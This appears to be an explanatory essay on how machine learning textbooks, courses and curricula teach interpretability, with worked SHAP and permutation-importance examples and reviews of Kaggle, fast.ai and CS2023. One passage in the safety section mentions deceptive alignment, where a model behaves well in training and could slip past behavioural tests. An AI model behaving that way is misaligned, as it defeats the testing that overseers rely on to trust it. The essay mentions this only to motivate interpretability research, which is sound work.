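# How machine learning courses and textbooks teach interpretability, and what engineers take from them

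## What interpretability is and the reasons given for teaching it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine learning model produces its outputs. A model is a rule that software has fitted to data. For example, software can use a record of past loans and who repaid them to produce a formula for scoring new applicants. Some of these formulas are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain billions of numbers, and the people who trained them cannot trace how they produced a particular answer. Engineers encounter interpretability in textbooks, online courses, certification exams and interview preparation, which give quite different reasons for learning it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether those reasons affect what engineers do when they decide that a model is ready to ship.

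Researchers have not settled on a definition of interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word to mean the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, because what counts as interpretable differs between domains. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which calls for firmer foundations in the field, used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

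### Models people can read, and explanations for the rest

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. Short decision trees and scorecards are the usual examples. The designer keeps the model simple by restricting its form, for instance by allowing only a few rules or by requiring that more debt can never improve a credit score. Rudin's best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts about as well.

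Even readable models are readable to different degrees. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Methods Overview* of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reserves the term "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if any qualify. In a regression with hundreds of features (inputs such as income), a reader can interpret each coefficient and still not understand the model as a whole.

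People compute post-hoc explanations after training, for models whose workings they cannot read directly. Rudin argues that if such an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. For example, a rearrest model might use age and criminal history but never see race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the first model's predictions with a rule about race. As an explanation of the first model, that rule would lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

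How well this objection applies depends on the kind of model. Rudin's evidence that simple models lose little accuracy comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful columns. Moshkovitz and colleagues (including Rudin) prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Post-hoc methods are often the only option for such systems.

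### Six methods

Permutation importance measures how heavily a model relies on one feature. To test income, for example, an engineer takes data on past applicants, shuffles the income column so that everyone has somebody else's income, and measures how much the model's error grows. According to *Introduction to Feature Importance*, a teaching text from LMU Munich, Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

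A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average score changes as one input changes. To plot the effect of income, an engineer sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the model's scores. The engineer repeats this at £30,000 and at higher incomes, then draws a line through the averages. Like permutation importance, the plot describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, so it cannot explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

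*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains single predictions. The software makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting words) and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The small model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the large model is highly non-linear even near the case.

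SHAP is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on Shapley values, a recipe from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. They proved that only one way of sharing out a prediction meets three conditions:

- The scores, added to a base value, give the model's output.
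- An absent feature scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have produced a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. They wanted explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and none of these purposes requires looking inside the model. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and the smallest change may be useless if it involves something the applicant cannot alter.

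Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a neural network's computations from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with LIME and SHAP. Those methods are used to explain why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic work aims to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. They found that one small network had learned to do modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with a method based on Fourier transforms. Nobody had designed the method, and the researchers understood it only in retrospect. Finding the right parts is hard because a single neuron often responds to several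 unrelated things.

### A loan score, divided between two features

SHAP comes up often and people often misread it, so a worked example is useful. Suppose a loan model calculates an approval score from income and debt. With no information about an applicant, the score is 0.50, the average. For one applicant, the score is 0.70 given only income, 0.40 given only debt, and 0.54 given both. How much of the final score is due to each feature?

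The answer depends on which feature comes first, so the Shapley method tries both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16 |
| Debt, then income | 0.54 − 0.40 = +0.14 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.17 | −0.13 |

The two averages sum to +0.04, the difference between 0.50 and 0.54. If the two effects simply added up, the score would be 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60. The actual score is 0.06 lower because of how this income and this debt combine. The averages don't show this interaction separately, because the method splits it equally between the features, subtracting 0.03 from each one's effect.

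With ten features there are 3,628,800 orders, so in practice the software approximates. A deeper difficulty is deciding what "knowing only income" means, because a fitted model still needs a value for debt. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the two main options. One averages the model's output over the debts of applicants who have this income, and the other uses debts drawn from all applicants. If high earners tend to carry large mortgages, the two options will give different figures in place of the example's 0.70, and so different explanations of the same decision. The second option also runs the model on made-up applicants unlike any in its training data. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof applies only after this choice is made, so it doesn't determine which option to use. *Towards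 Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes misleading SHAP scores to this choice and proposes corrected scores based on a different one.

### Three questions for the same numbers

A course's framing is the main reason it gives for learning interpretability. The three framings that matter most here each amount to a different question about the numbers +0.17 and −0.13.

In the debugging framing, students learn interpretability as a way to find errors in data, features or models and to improve them. They check whether the signs and sizes make sense. In this example they do, since income counts in the applicant's favour, debt counts against them, and neither figure is absurd. If debt had come out at +0.13, a sensible engineer would check whether somebody had swapped the labels for "repaid" and "defaulted", a mistake that Molnar mentions in the chapter *Goals of Interpretability*.

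Explanations have revealed flaws in models that accuracy scores did not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on data held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

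A strange number is worth investigating, but developers can't conclude much from a plausible one. Kumar and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for judging from Shapley values whether a model is acceptable, so developers can read into the values what they expected to find.

The compliance framing presents interpretability as a way to meet legal duties, pass audits or follow company policy. The concern is whether a refused applicant can get a specific and true reason. If the cut-off is 0.60, a result of 0.54 means refusal. Debt has the only negative score, so the lender's letter would presumably cite it. O'Reilly's *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* explains that lenders call such automatically generated reasons "reason codes".

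That letter is fairly specific, but it has two problems. SHAP explains why this applicant scored above average, at 0.54 rather than 0.50, but the applicant wants to know why the score fell short of 0.60. The letter also implies that less debt would have meant a better score, which the SHAP value doesn't guarantee. Kumar and colleagues give a small counterexample, a model with one feature x, averaging 0, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and a Shapley value of +2, which looks like a reason to raise x further. But 2 is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower it.

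If the lender has constrained its model so that more debt never improves the result, the implied advice to reduce debt is at least not harmful, but the constraint guarantees this, not SHAP. A counterfactual is easier to defend because anyone with access to the model can enter the lower debt and check the result.

Repeatability is also a problem for a lender. SHAP fills in missing features from a sample of reference cases, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations for the same person and model. The numbers might change only slightly in a model with two features, but with thirty the differences could change which reason the lender gives in the letter.

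In the safety framing, interpretability is needed to know whether a capable AI system will behave acceptably in situations where nobody has tested it. The loan numbers can't show this because they only compare one applicant with one reference group. Suppose the lender starts accepting self-employed people whose income triples one year and drops to zero the next. Two models could have the same figures throughout the table and still treat these applicants in opposite ways.

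Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result about attribution methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and when a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's score must depend only on its own effect. For such methods, and for any reasonably flexible class of models, a person reading the scores cannot in general beat random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes, even near the case being explained. This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't mean that SHAP misleads every time, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on relevant cases.

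Listing the relevant situations beforehand is feasible for a loan model but not for a general-purpose AI system. Barez and colleagues also warn that behavioural tests can miss deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for reasons that will not last. Mechanistic interpretability is partly an attempt to address these limits of testing. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting behaviour in unseen situations among its goals, though this goal is still far from being met. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

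### Winning trust and learning about the data

Courses give two other reasons, distinct from these three. One is trust. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that people will not use a model they do not trust, and they separate trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Lundberg and Lee write of "appropriate user trust", and "appropriate" matters because an explanation that makes people comfortable with a bad model does harm. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 instances of people working with AI in high-stakes settings and found that Shapley explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance.

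The other reason is to learn about the data, and through it about the world. Molnar lists three goals, which are to improve a model, to justify it and to discover insights. For the third, he cites researchers who used a random forest to study how fertiliser affects almond yields, and for whom the prediction alone was of little use. But to draw conclusions about the world from a model, researchers need to argue that its structure reflects the world, and several models can predict equally well while suggesting different explanations.

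Molnar describes a hospital model that shows how this differs from debugging. The model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors treated those patients sooner and more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have been dangerous.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and let them pick several goals. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each chosen by 58.8%, while 52.9% chose debugging and 8.8%, or three people, chose compliance with regulations. The sample is small and probably overrepresents enthusiasts, and interviews at firms suggest that engineers mostly use explanations for debugging. Still, an analysis of courses that recognised only debugging, compliance and safety would miss a lot of what people want from these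 methods.

### Reading a course for its framing

The stated reason, the opening example, the assigned task and the graded work all show how a course or book frames interpretability. The stated reason is the easiest to find but the least reliable, because a preface can list any number of benefits. An opening example has to be more specific. Molnar's *Introduction* begins with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the questioner's face, and then describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Both stories are about detecting right answers reached for the wrong reason, which suggests debugging as the purpose, although the chapter also lists trust and insight as benefits.

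Tasks and grades matter more, since they determine what students have to practise. Students who have to find the faulty column in a dataset develop a different habit from students who have to write a letter to a refused applicant, even if both use SHAP. Answering a multiple-choice question about which tool produces feature attributions doesn't develop either habit.

One course can present interpretability as serving several aims. *Interpretation Goals*, a set of slides from a course at LMU Munich, lists four: gaining global insights, debugging and auditing models, understanding and controlling individual predictions, and justification and fairness. It would be a mistake to classify such a course under a single aim, so it is more useful to look at which aim its exercises address.

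The courses, books and exams in the following sections were chosen for their reach and variety. Because they are a selection and not a census, the number that share a framing can't be used to estimate how common it is in teaching overall. Even a plainly stated framing doesn't show what engineers do with it when they have a model to release.

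## General textbooks and engineering courses

Many engineers first learn machine learning from a general book or course, where interpretability is one topic among dozens. Most of the books give it a few pages at most, usually in connection with fairness or transparency. They cover debugging in far more depth, but mostly teach methods other than interpretability for it.

The works in the table below differ a lot in purpose. Géron's *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn, Keras, and TensorFlow* (2022) teaches programmers through code, and Géron followed it with *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn and PyTorch* (2025). Chip Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) is about keeping models working in a business. *Machine Learning Systems*, a free online textbook, covers similar topics and includes a chapter called *Responsible AI*. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep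 Learning* (2016) and Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) explain how neural networks work, while Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023) is a graduate reference of more than 1,200 pages. The table also includes two free online courses, fast.ai's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders* and Google's *Machine Learning Crash Course*.

| Work | Room for interpretability | Where it stands | Reason given |
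|---|---|---|---|
| Géron, 2022 edition | A box and about one page; a second box* | Decision trees and random forests; attention* | Avoiding unfair decisions, choosing features; debugging, law* |
| Géron, 2025 edition | In none of the publisher's six learning goals; text not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | No chapter | – | – |
| Prince | Part of a chapter | Ethics | Lack of explainability is a potential harm |
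| Murphy | A chapter of 30 pages | Advanced topics | Unknowns and under-specified goals |
| Huyen* | A short section, and a passage on feature importance | Introduction; feature engineering | Trust, detecting bias, debugging |
| *Machine Learning Systems*, 2024 version | Part of a chapter; current version not checked | *Responsible AI* | Transparency |
| fast.ai* | Much of a lesson | Models for tabular data | Understanding the data, simplifying the model, finding errors |
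| Google* | No module | – | – |

An asterisk marks entries that rest on general knowledge of the work and not on a check of its current text.

### A tree that readers can check

Géron introduces decision trees with a model that identifies irises from the length and width of their petals. If a petal is no longer than 2.45 cm, the tree predicts *Iris setosa*. For longer petals, it predicts *versicolor* up to a width of 1.75 cm and *virginica* above that. Of the 54 training flowers in the *versicolor* group, 49 were *versicolor*, so the tree gives every new flower in that group a 90.7% chance of being *versicolor*. Géron points out that a flower with petals 6 cm long and 1.5 cm wide also gets 90.7%, although it is most likely a *virginica*.

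Anyone can find this flaw by reading the model, but Géron mentions it as a detail of how trees estimate probabilities and discusses interpretability separately, in a box about "white box" and "black box" models. Trees are white boxes because a person can apply their rules by hand. With a random forest or a neural network, a person can check every calculation and still be unable to explain the answer in simple terms. A network that recognises someone in a photograph may have used their eyes, or the couch they were sitting on. Géron says this matters because, for example, a system should not make unfair decisions.

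Trees are also unstable. Training a tree twice on the same data can produce two very different trees, because the software picks candidate features at random. Géron treats this as a problem for prediction and solves it by averaging many trees into a random forest, which people can't read as they can a single tree. But the instability is a problem for interpretation too, because if two trees predict about equally well and use different splits, neither is a reliable guide to what distinguishes the species.

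Feature importance makes up for some of that loss, and Géron gives it about one page. Each question in a tree splits the training examples into less mixed groups. The software averages how much the questions that use a feature reduce the mixing, weighting each question by the number of examples that reach it, and scales the scores to add up to 1. In a forest trained on the irises, petal length gets 44%, petal width 42%, sepal length 11% and sepal width 2%. Géron recommends these scores for getting a quick idea of which features matter, especially when choosing which ones to keep. The scores come entirely from the training data, so a feature that only helped the trees fit noise can score well.

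In the exercises on trees, students work out how deep an unrestricted tree will grow, how mixed its groups are and whether a shallower tree would perform better on new data. So they practise fitting trees more than scrutinising them.

A later passage, on neural networks that learn which parts of an input to attend to, comes closer to presenting interpretability as a debugging tool. It describes the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures, and suggests adding training pictures of dogs in snow and wolves without it. It also mentions that the law may require explanations for loan decisions. The book as a whole therefore gives fairness, debugging and compliance as reasons for interpretability, each in a few sentences.

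### Ethics chapters and advanced chapters

Prince leaves interpretability to the final chapter of *Understanding Deep Learning*, which is on ethics. *Deep Learning and Ethics* (LaCroix and Prince, 2023) lists lack of explainability among the potential harms of AI, alongside algorithmic bias, privacy violations, militarisation and fraud. On RBC Borealis's page about the book, Prince explains that LaCroix, a philosopher, essentially wrote the chapter, and that Prince worked on making it accessible to engineers. LaCroix and Prince want engineers to take responsibility for what they develop and to be critical of the idea that science can be free of values.

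This treats the lack of an explanation as a wrong in itself, whether or not the model has a bug or the law requires a reason. The position is serious, but it gives engineers little to do day to day. *Responsible AI* has a similar emphasis. It presents explainability as a principle that improves transparency, and lists robustness and safety techniques separately, as protection against inputs designed to fool a model. It also presents accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off, though Rudin's work on tabular data suggests that developers often have to give up very little accuracy.

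Murphy's book has by far the fullest treatment, in a chapter by the interpretability researchers Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez. The chapter begins with "unknowns and under-specifications". A goal is under-specified if the score a model is trained to maximise leaves out something people care about. For example, the pneumonia model's predictions matched the records but were dangerous to rely on when deciding who needed urgent care. If people could list everything they wanted from a model, they could test for each item, so interpretability is most useful for requirements that nobody thought to list. This argument is close to the safety framing, but it applies to small hospital models as much as to powerful AI systems.

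The chapter spends slightly more pages on evaluating explanations than on the methods that produce them, and it describes post-hoc explanations as only partial views of a model. One of its tests is whether an explanation helps a person perform a particular task. The chapter would be useful preparation for anyone about to run SHAP, but many engineers may never reach it because it starts on page 1061 of an advanced textbook.

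### Debugging without explanations

*Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, has no chapter on interpretability, which is not very surprising since it was published in 2016, the year LIME appeared. It does include debugging advice, such as looking at the mistakes a model makes with the most confidence. The example is a system that read house numbers from Google Street View photographs. When engineers sorted its mistakes by confidence, they saw that an earlier step was cropping the photographs too tightly and cutting off digits. They could fix the cropping without knowing how the network recognised a digit.

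An earlier version of Google's course had a similar exercise about a model that predicted cancer from medical records and did well in testing but badly on new patients. One of its inputs was the hospital's name, and some hospitals specialise in cancer, so the name partly revealed the diagnosis. Students were supposed to work this out by thinking about what each column contained. A feature attribution might have drawn their attention to the hospital's name much sooner, but the course doesn't teach feature attribution. Its fairness module has students compare a model's errors across groups of people, which shows whom a problem affects but not which input causes it.

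fast.ai is the main exception. In its lesson on tabular data, students predict the auction prices of bulldozers with a random forest and then use the forest to study the data. They rank the features by importance, drop the weak ones and check that accuracy holds up. In the accompanying book this reduces 78 columns to 21. They also draw partial dependence plots and break individual predictions down by feature.

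Jeremy Howard, one of fast.ai's founders, describes a competition to predict which research grants a university would win. His model was right more than 95% of the time, and its importance scores showed that it relied heavily on whether certain fields were blank. The university had filled in those fields only after a grant succeeded. A model using them would have been useless for new applications, and testing could not have revealed this because the test data had the same gaps.

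Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* also connects interpretability with debugging. Huyen considers interpretability a requirement for most uses in industry, because users need to trust decisions and detect bias, and developers need to find out what is wrong with a model. However, the book's advice on testing is mostly to change inputs and watch the outputs. For example, an engineer might change the race of a loan applicant and check that the model's score stays the same.

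### What the curriculum guidelines require

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), usually called CS2023, is a common reference for universities. Two professional computing societies, ACM and IEEE-CS, wrote it with AAAI, a professional society for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, the computing societies issue such guidelines about every ten years, and institutions worldwide use them, from community colleges to research universities.

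The guidelines have three levels. Every computer science graduate should know the "CS Core", students who go deeper into an area should know its "KA Core" (for "knowledge area"), and everything else is optional. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Eaton, Dodds and colleagues, 2024) mentions interpretability at all three levels.

| Level | What students should cover | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Every graduate | The importance of understanding what a model is doing and where it falls short | Machine learning evaluation |
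| Every graduate | Trust and explainability | Societal impact of AI |
| Students going deeper | Explainability | Ethics for machine learning |
| Optional | LIME, Shapley values, interpretable models | Explainable and interpretable machine learning |

The first row is closest to the debugging framing because it includes understanding a model as part of evaluating it. But the methods for this are optional, so a university can follow the guidelines without having any student compute a feature attribution. Eaton and colleagues give 17 sample learning outcomes for machine learning, none of which requires students to explain a prediction. In the unit on societal impact, students are expected to identify issues of trust and explainability in a real application, which they could do in an essay.

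The CS Core also has only 12 hours for all of AI, including four for machine learning and three for applications and societal impact. Those three hours have to cover six societal topics, including trust and explainability, as well as at least one application and the AI systems that generate text and images. If a lecturer spent an hour on applications, an hour on generative systems, and an hour divided equally among the societal topics, trust and explainability would get ten minutes.

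Students who take a full machine learning course should learn more about interpretability. The suggested course lasts 44 hours, and its objective is partly that students can "explain how to interpret the resulting models" and describe the models' shortcomings. Eaton and colleagues also advise lecturers to teach explainability alongside the methods it concerns, rather than in a separate ethics class. Géron's box follows this advice better than Prince's final chapter does, because it appears beside the decision tree it describes.

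### The case for brief coverage

The obvious defence is that students in a first course must learn to build and test models before they learn to explain them. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the topics required of every graduate as "kept to a minimum", and small colleges have to be able to teach them. The same hours are also needed for other topics. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records a complaint that a draft of the AI guidelines looked "very archaic" because nearly everything is now deep learning. The commenter thought that a student who followed the draft could not get a job in AI.

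There is also a good argument for teaching interpretability after the basics. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled, so students need to know how to measure error first. SHAP compares a case with a set of reference cases, and a student who doesn't understand the choice of reference cases will probably misread the result. A rushed lesson might even do harm, because there is evidence that Shapley explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their performance.

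But testing alone would not have caught the mistake in the grant model, or in the classifier that identified atheists' posts from message headers, because the test data had the same flaw as the training data. Students who learn only to hold back some data and check the score would have released both models. fast.ai teaches interpretability within an introductory course, and a small exercise on Géron's iris tree would take minutes. The argument about order therefore supports teaching interpretability after testing, but not leaving it out. Some teachers at the universities of Edinburgh and Linköping complain that courses neglect explanation.

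### When the model belongs to someone else

Many engineers now build products on language models trained by other companies, which their firms pay to use over the internet. Huyen's *AI Engineering* (2025), a textbook for this kind of work, has no chapter on interpretability. Two of its ten chapters are about evaluation, and others cover writing instructions for models, supplying them with documents, adapting them with further training and running them cheaply.

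When a product misbehaves, engineers learn to study its outputs. *AI Evals for Engineers & PMs*, a course that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar began teaching in 2025, has a particularly clear procedure:

1. Collect traces. A trace is a record of one run of the product, including the user's message, the instructions, any documents the software looked up, and the reply.
2. Read about a hundred of them and write a note on the first thing that went wrong in each.
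3. Group the notes into types of failure and count them.
4. Fix the simple problems, and write evals (tests that score outputs) for the ones likely to come back.

Suppose a lender's chatbot tells a customer that repaying a loan early is free, when there is actually a fee. If the trace shows that the software looked up an old price list, an engineer can replace the list and use ordinary code to check that future replies give the right fee. If the chatbot instead had the correct list and ignored it, the engineer can reword the instructions or try another model and rerun the evals to see whether the failures become rarer, but neither step reveals why the model ignored the list.

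Some failures, such as a rude or evasive reply, are too vague for code to check. Engineers often use a second language model as a judge for these, and Husain and Shankar teach them to compare its verdicts with a person's. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 10 replies out of 100 are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with the person 90% of the time but catches no bad replies. The engineer therefore has to measure separately how many good replies the judge accepts and how many bad ones it rejects.

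The practice of studying a model's mistakes is older than language models. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended looking at confident mistakes, and Andrew Ng taught error counting in a 2017 course on running machine learning projects. Ng's example is a cat detector with an error rate of 10%. An engineer looks at 100 of its mistakes and counts how many are pictures of dogs. If 5 are, solving the dog problem completely would only reduce the error rate to 9.5%, but if 50 are, the rate could fall to 5%. Counting shows which problem is worth fixing first, which an explanation of a single mistake can't do. In *Agentic AI* (2025), Ng applies the same idea to systems that work in several steps, and has students count how often each step goes wrong.

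These courses leave out interpretability mainly because firms that rent a model usually can't see its weights and activations, which mechanistic interpretability requires. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can also help engineers understand its answers, but Huyen notes that many providers reveal few or none of them, partly because competitors could use them to copy the model.

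But access doesn't explain everything, because LIME only needs to run a model on altered inputs, and anyone who rents a language model can do that. An engineer could delete one document at a time from the lender's chatbot and see when the wrong answer disappears. However, LIME was designed for models that return a score, whereas a chatbot returns paragraphs that may vary from one run to the next. The engineer would need many paid runs and a way to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. Engineers do run small experiments of this kind, but their courses generally call them prompt testing.

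Access to the weights wouldn't solve the problem on its own either. Firms can download some capable models and inspect every number in them, but mechanistic methods can't yet reliably explain such models' failures. An engineer with a deadline does better to spend an afternoon reading a hundred traces. But evals cover only the failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. A new instruction may fix every known case of the chatbot ignoring its price list, but the engineer still won't know whether the model will ignore the next document it receives.

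## Kaggle's short course on explainability

Kaggle, a website best known for data science competitions, also offers free short courses, including one taught by Dan Becker that is entirely about interpretability. Becker gives debugging as the first reason to learn explanations, whereas general textbooks mostly teach debugging without them. Class Central's catalogue entry for the course, *Machine Learning Explainability*, lists five lessons: uses for model insights, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, SHAP values, and advanced uses of SHAP.

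Several learners have published notes on the course. *Machine Learning Explainability* (McCabe, 2020) is an especially full set, and McCabe credits Kaggle as the source. McCabe begins by conceding that many people are right to call machine learning models black boxes, in the sense that most data scientists don't yet know how to extract insights from them. This view is optimistic because it treats the black box as a gap in the engineer's skills, whereas Rudin would say that the problem is the model.

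### Five uses, with debugging first

The first lesson gives five uses for insights into a model. It includes debugging because real data is dirty, the code engineers write to clean it adds more mistakes, and some columns leak the answer by including information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. This last problem, called target leakage, occurred in the grant competition. *Use Cases for Model Insights* (2019), another learner's notes, ranks debugging among the most valuable uses because bugs are common and can be disastrous.

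Two other uses also help build a better model. Knowing which features matter helps an engineer create new ones, especially when there are hundreds of columns, and helps a business decide which new data is worth paying for. The remaining two uses are informing decisions that people make themselves and building trust in a model. *Use Cases for Model Insights* (2024) lists the same five uses, so they seem not to have changed in five years.

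The law comes up only once in McCabe's notes, in the SHAP lesson, where a bank has a legal duty to explain each loan it refuses. Safety doesn't come up at all. The course presents explainability mainly as a way to debug models, in the broad sense that includes improving them, and secondarily as a way to build trust.

The advice on trust is a little worrying. McCabe's notes recommend showing people insights that fit their general understanding of the problem. This will probably build trust, but it would build just as much trust in a bad model whose explanations happen to look sensible.

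### Shuffling a column

The second lesson introduces permutation importance with a model that predicts people's height at age 20 from data about them at age 10. Shuffling their heights at age 10 would ruin the predictions, while shuffling the number of socks they owned would make little difference.

The calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose a model predicts that one of a football team's players will win man of the match if the team scored at least two goals. Here are ten teams, before and after shuffling the goals column.

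| Team | Won award | Goals | Prediction | Shuffled goals | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | Yes | 1 | No |
| B | Yes | 2 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| C | Yes | 2 | Yes | 0 | No |
| D | Yes | 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| E | Yes | 1 | No | 2 | Yes |
| F | No | 2 | Yes | 1 | No |
| G | No | 0 | No | 4 | Yes |
| H | No | 1 | No | 0 | No |
| I | No | 0 | No | 2 | Yes |
| J | No | 1 | No | 1 | No |

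Before shuffling, the model is right about eight teams out of ten, an accuracy of 0.8. After goals are shuffled, it is right about six, so this shuffle gives goals an importance of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A different shuffle can give a different result, so the software repeats the shuffle and averages the results. The accuracy averages 0.5 over all possible shuffles, which gives goals an average importance of 0.3. The model doesn't use yellow cards, so shuffling them doesn't change the accuracy and their importance is zero.

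Becker's own example uses real statistics from the 2018 World Cup and a random forest. The forest learns from 96 records, one for each team in each match, and the software tests it on the other 32. These are four of the 18 results in McCabe's notes:

| Feature | Importance | Variation between shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Goals scored | 0.1750 | ± 0.0848 |
| Distance covered | 0.0500 | ± 0.0637 |
| Yellow cards | 0.0437 | ± 0.0637 |
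| Passes | −0.0500 | ± 0.0637 |

The negative score for passes means that the model did better after the shuffle. McCabe rightly attributes this to luck, which matters more in small datasets. But the score for distance covered, which ranks second out of 18 features, is exactly as far above zero as the score for passes is below it. With 32 test records, a score of 0.05 amounts to fewer than two predictions. Goals scored is the only feature whose importance is larger than its own variation, so the other features can't really be ranked, yet McCabe suggests that football fans may have views on whether their order is surprising.

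The score also depends on how good the model is. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a popular Python library, warns that a feature with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one. Another version of the page adds that features that matter on the training data but not on held-back data may be causing the model to overfit, meaning that it has learned noise. Comparing importance on the training and held-back data is therefore a way to check for bugs. Correlated features can also distort the scores, as Politecnico di Torino (2025) teaches in a lab using Titanic passenger data.

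### The taxi exercise

The third lesson covers partial dependence plots. In *partial dependence plots*, Mburu (2022) works through what appears to be the exercise from Becker's course, though without naming Kaggle. Students get data on New York taxi rides and train a random forest to predict the fare from where each ride started and ended. They then plot how the average predicted fare changes with pickup longitude and explain the plot's shape.

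The plot of predicted fare against pickup longitude is roughly U-shaped. Mburu attributes this to distance, since a pickup near the middle of the map tends to mean a shorter trip and so a lower predicted fare. The data has no distance column, so distance is available to the forest only through the coordinates. Students then add two columns, for the distance travelled east–west and north–south, train a second forest and draw the plot again. The new line is almost flat. Mburu concludes that pickup longitude has very little effect on the prediction once the model takes distance into account.

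That exercise is good because students have to form a hypothesis about why the model behaves as it does, change the data and see whether the plot changes as expected. Kaggle's notebooks usually mark code automatically, but for questions of interpretation they display a sample answer for students to compare with their own.

The flat line is also based partly on impossible rides. A ride from longitude −73.97 to −73.95 covers an east–west distance of 0.02 degrees. To draw the plot, the software moves the pickup to, say, −73.91 and leaves every other column alone. The ride now covers 0.04 degrees, but the distance column still contains 0.02. The forest's training data contained no such rides. The conclusion about distance is still plausible, because fares do depend on distance. In a less familiar subject, a student could not easily tell whether a flat line described the model's normal behaviour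 or its predictions for impossible cases.

### SHAP values and plots

The fourth lesson covers single predictions. The football model gives one team a 0.70 chance of winning the award, against a baseline of 0.4979. The team's two goals raise the prediction the most, and its share of possession lowers it.

In *shap values*, a learner's page that seems to follow this lesson, the client is a hospital that has been sending patients home too early. Doctors will make the final decision about each patient, and they hope the model will highlight things to consider. This is an example of the fourth use the course gives for explanations, informing human decisions. The columns include race and gender, so a teacher could easily use the same data for an exercise on discrimination law.

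The last lesson combines SHAP values from many predictions. A feature with medium permutation importance could matter a lot in a few cases or moderately in all of them. A SHAP summary plot shows which is true, because it has a dot for every case. In the football data, yellow cards usually make little difference to the prediction, but in one extreme case they lower it sharply.

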